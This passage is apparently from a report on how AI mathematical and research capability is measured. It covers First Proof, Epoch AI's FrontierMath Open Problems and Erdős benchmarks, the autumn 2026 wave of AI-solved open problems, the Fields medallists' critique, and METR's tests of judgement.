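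With only 11 tasks, even a perfect score would have a 95% Wilson interval with a lower bound of 74%. Expert ratings can also saturate. Once every model's work is acceptable, raters have to choose the better piece, and they may struggle to judge work better than their own.

Research mathematics has nearly reached that point on one test. First Proof, a non-profit project, asks mathematicians for problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. The third batch had ten problems, each with a solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded anonymous answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. They deducted points for wrong answers so that systems would leave blank any problems they couldn't solve.

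According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times, solved nine for $1,888. Both scores were two problems higher than in the previous batch, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Ten problems are too few to rank the leaders, since the 95% Wilson intervals overlap, running from 60% to 98% for nine solved problems and from 40% to 89% for seven.

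The writing grades leave more room for improvement. Reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses got negative average scores. To see whether later systems do better, the organisers need ten new problems and another panel of experts for each batch.

### Unsolved problems that a computer can check

If nobody has solved a problem, no solution can leak into a model's training data, but a correct solution can be hard to recognise. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which started in early 2026 with 14 problems, uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

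One unsolved problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can check a proposed grid almost at once because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the checking program tries it on numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every whole number, but doesn't prove it.

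Professional mathematicians supply the problems. According to Epoch AI's launch post, *FrontierMath*, they rate the importance of a solution from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried the problem and how long the best-qualified one would need for a 50% chance of solving it. The time estimates ranged from one week to ten years, though the mathematicians emphasised that these guesses might be no better than noise.

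Some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI aimed for at least an 80% chance that each one was solvable, but the mathematicians were often unsure. A model may therefore fail because no such solution exists.

Some checking programs also had faults. In July, when the benchmark grew to 50 problems, Epoch AI removed two because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, according to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page. One of these, about the number of moves needed to untie a knot, had been the launch post's example of a breakthrough. Epoch AI removed other problems because a solution would not have been important enough.

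In August, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to the Hadamard problem and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counted this as a solution by AI. Another problem was to find a polynomial with an unusual kind of symmetry. Epoch AI initially credited people with solving it, because one author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

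Epoch AI did not design this benchmark to produce a score for comparing models. Once someone solves a problem, later models could look up the solution, so the problem is no longer a fair test.

### The 68 Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős does give each model a score. It uses problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. He had criticised using the whole list as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He looked for difficult problems whose solution, if a person found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

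The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. The benchmark can therefore include problems that ask for a general proof, and a model can solve a false conjecture by disproving it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that 50 of the statements came from an existing library and that AI translated the other 18 into Lean. Bloom then reviewed those translations.

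Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. The table covers all its attempts, including those in the benchmark run.

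| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős suspected that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable large n, the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

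One of the two disproofs of problem 1 came during the benchmark run, but it did not count towards the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. With a limit of $410, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

The benchmark scores barely separate the models. If two models were equally good, a split of two problems to none would still occur by chance half the time. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 0.8% to 10%, which overlaps the interval for a score of zero, which runs up to 5.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every repeated attempt, which is better evidence that it has an ability the others lack, at least on those problems.

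Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

### The solutions of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing results from an unreleased model on open problems across mathematics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean for 42%.

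The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it and fully solved about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported 45%. Success rates on unsolved problems depend heavily on which problems the testers choose, so a rate is hard to interpret without the full list of attempts.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an outside count, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, as a measure of how much they were discussed. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

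AI can do more than find counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

The number of mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, not how difficult it is. For example, papers mention the Riemann hypothesis partly because many theorems assume it is true. The count also combines different models, budgets and amounts of human help, so it can't rank individual models, but it does show how fast mathematicians and AI together are solving famous problems.

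### What kind of test item is an unsolved problem?

An unsolved problem avoids the main faults of an exam question. It has no answer key that could be memorised or contain mistakes, and its difficulty isn't limited by what the author can solve. A solution is also valuable in itself. Solving an Erdős problem is research mathematics, so there is no question of whether the skill carries over.

Contamination can still occur in a weaker form, because most of a solution may already exist in a paper that the experts overlooked. The model would then have found a connection rather than a new method. Epoch AI also wants to know whether AI can invent new theory to solve a problem. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that up to July, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques.

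A set of unsolved problems is a flawed measure of capability because it is too hard, whereas a saturated exam is too easy. When four of five models score zero, the test can't rank those four. A nearly complete proof usually earns nothing, so a model may improve for months before its score rises.

The difficulty of each problem is also unknown in advance. A conjecture may have remained open for decades because it is very hard, or because few people worked on it. The time one solver took doesn't establish how hard the problem is either, since a different approach might have been much quicker.

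The problems also run out. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). If a later model's training data might include those solutions, testers can compare models fairly on the other 51, but those are probably harder. Mathematicians can supply new problems, though choosing them and writing them in a form that a computer can check takes expert time.

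Unsolved problems are therefore better for finding out when AI can first do something than for ranking models. Exams with known answers can still rank models if the questions are hard enough.

### Is solving a problem the same as understanding it?

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

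A proof can show that a statement is true without helping anyone see why. Few people will learn much from reading 1.2 million lines of Lean. If companies compete on the number of problems solved, they have little reason to spend time explaining the solutions.

One reply is that a proxy may be good enough for measuring a model. A system that solves a problem many experts have failed to solve has a strong ability, whether or not anyone learns from the proof. This answers the doubt about measurement but not the complaint about harm, since an accurate test can still encourage the wrong kind of work.

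Another reply is that the solutions can lead to understanding later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things, some with practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

Some mathematicians have already found ideas worth studying in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that a technique he had relied on appeared in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. This is some evidence that the proofs contain something to understand, though a reaction written within days of the release can't show how much mathematicians will eventually learn from them.

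Testers could also measure more of what mathematicians value. First Proof's experts already grade exposition and citations, and the models do worse on these than on correctness. None of these tests measures the ability to find a good problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should be than to prove them.

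### METR's tests of judgement

Finding a good question is one of many tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues included some of these tasks in METR's November update on AI's ability to do AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Models have also improved on the same task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being good enough to use. The scores are also opinions about plans, and Si and colleagues' study of research ideas found that such opinions can change once somebody carries out the plan.

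In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier tested Claude Opus 5.5 on such a task, called LMCA. The non-profit Redwood Research created LMCA, which contains more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and the model each score the arguments, and testers compare the scores.

LMCA therefore has a kind of answer key, but it consists of experts' opinions instead of facts. Since experts disagree with each other, a fair target for a model is to match them as well as another expert does. A model that identified a flaw in an argument that the experts had missed would lose points.

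### Does progress carry over to work that is hard to check?

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is easiest in mathematics and coding, and much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models might therefore become superhuman at verifiable tasks while improving slowly at everything else.

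Todd argues that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones.

He supports this with trends from several kinds of work:

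- On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a benchmark of legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 could not complete any in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.
- On a benchmark of research taste, models design experiments to find the best way to achieve a goal, such as adapting a model to a task. Those with better taste reach the same result with less computing.

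These trends are evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and coding. But each benchmark measures judgement in a form that somebody can score. The experiments in the research-taste test, for example, produce a measurable result with limited computing. Choosing a research programme that proves valuable in ten years also takes taste, and no benchmark can yet show whether models are getting better at that.

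Other evidence suggests that models do lag on open-ended tasks. METR (2026) found in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Epoch AI found the same contrast between well-defined tasks and those that need broader judgement in a trial on its own work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

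All three findings concern how good models are at one time, so they are compatible with Todd's claim that models are behind but catching up. Evidence about how fast models are improving is more relevant. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics. Todd concedes something similar for a few skills, though he thinks even these are probably improving fast. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the lag will last.

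To measure the lag, testers would have to give each new generation of models the same judgement tasks and have experts rate the results without knowing which model produced them. METR's two ratings, made a year apart, are a start but don't establish a rate of improvement. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
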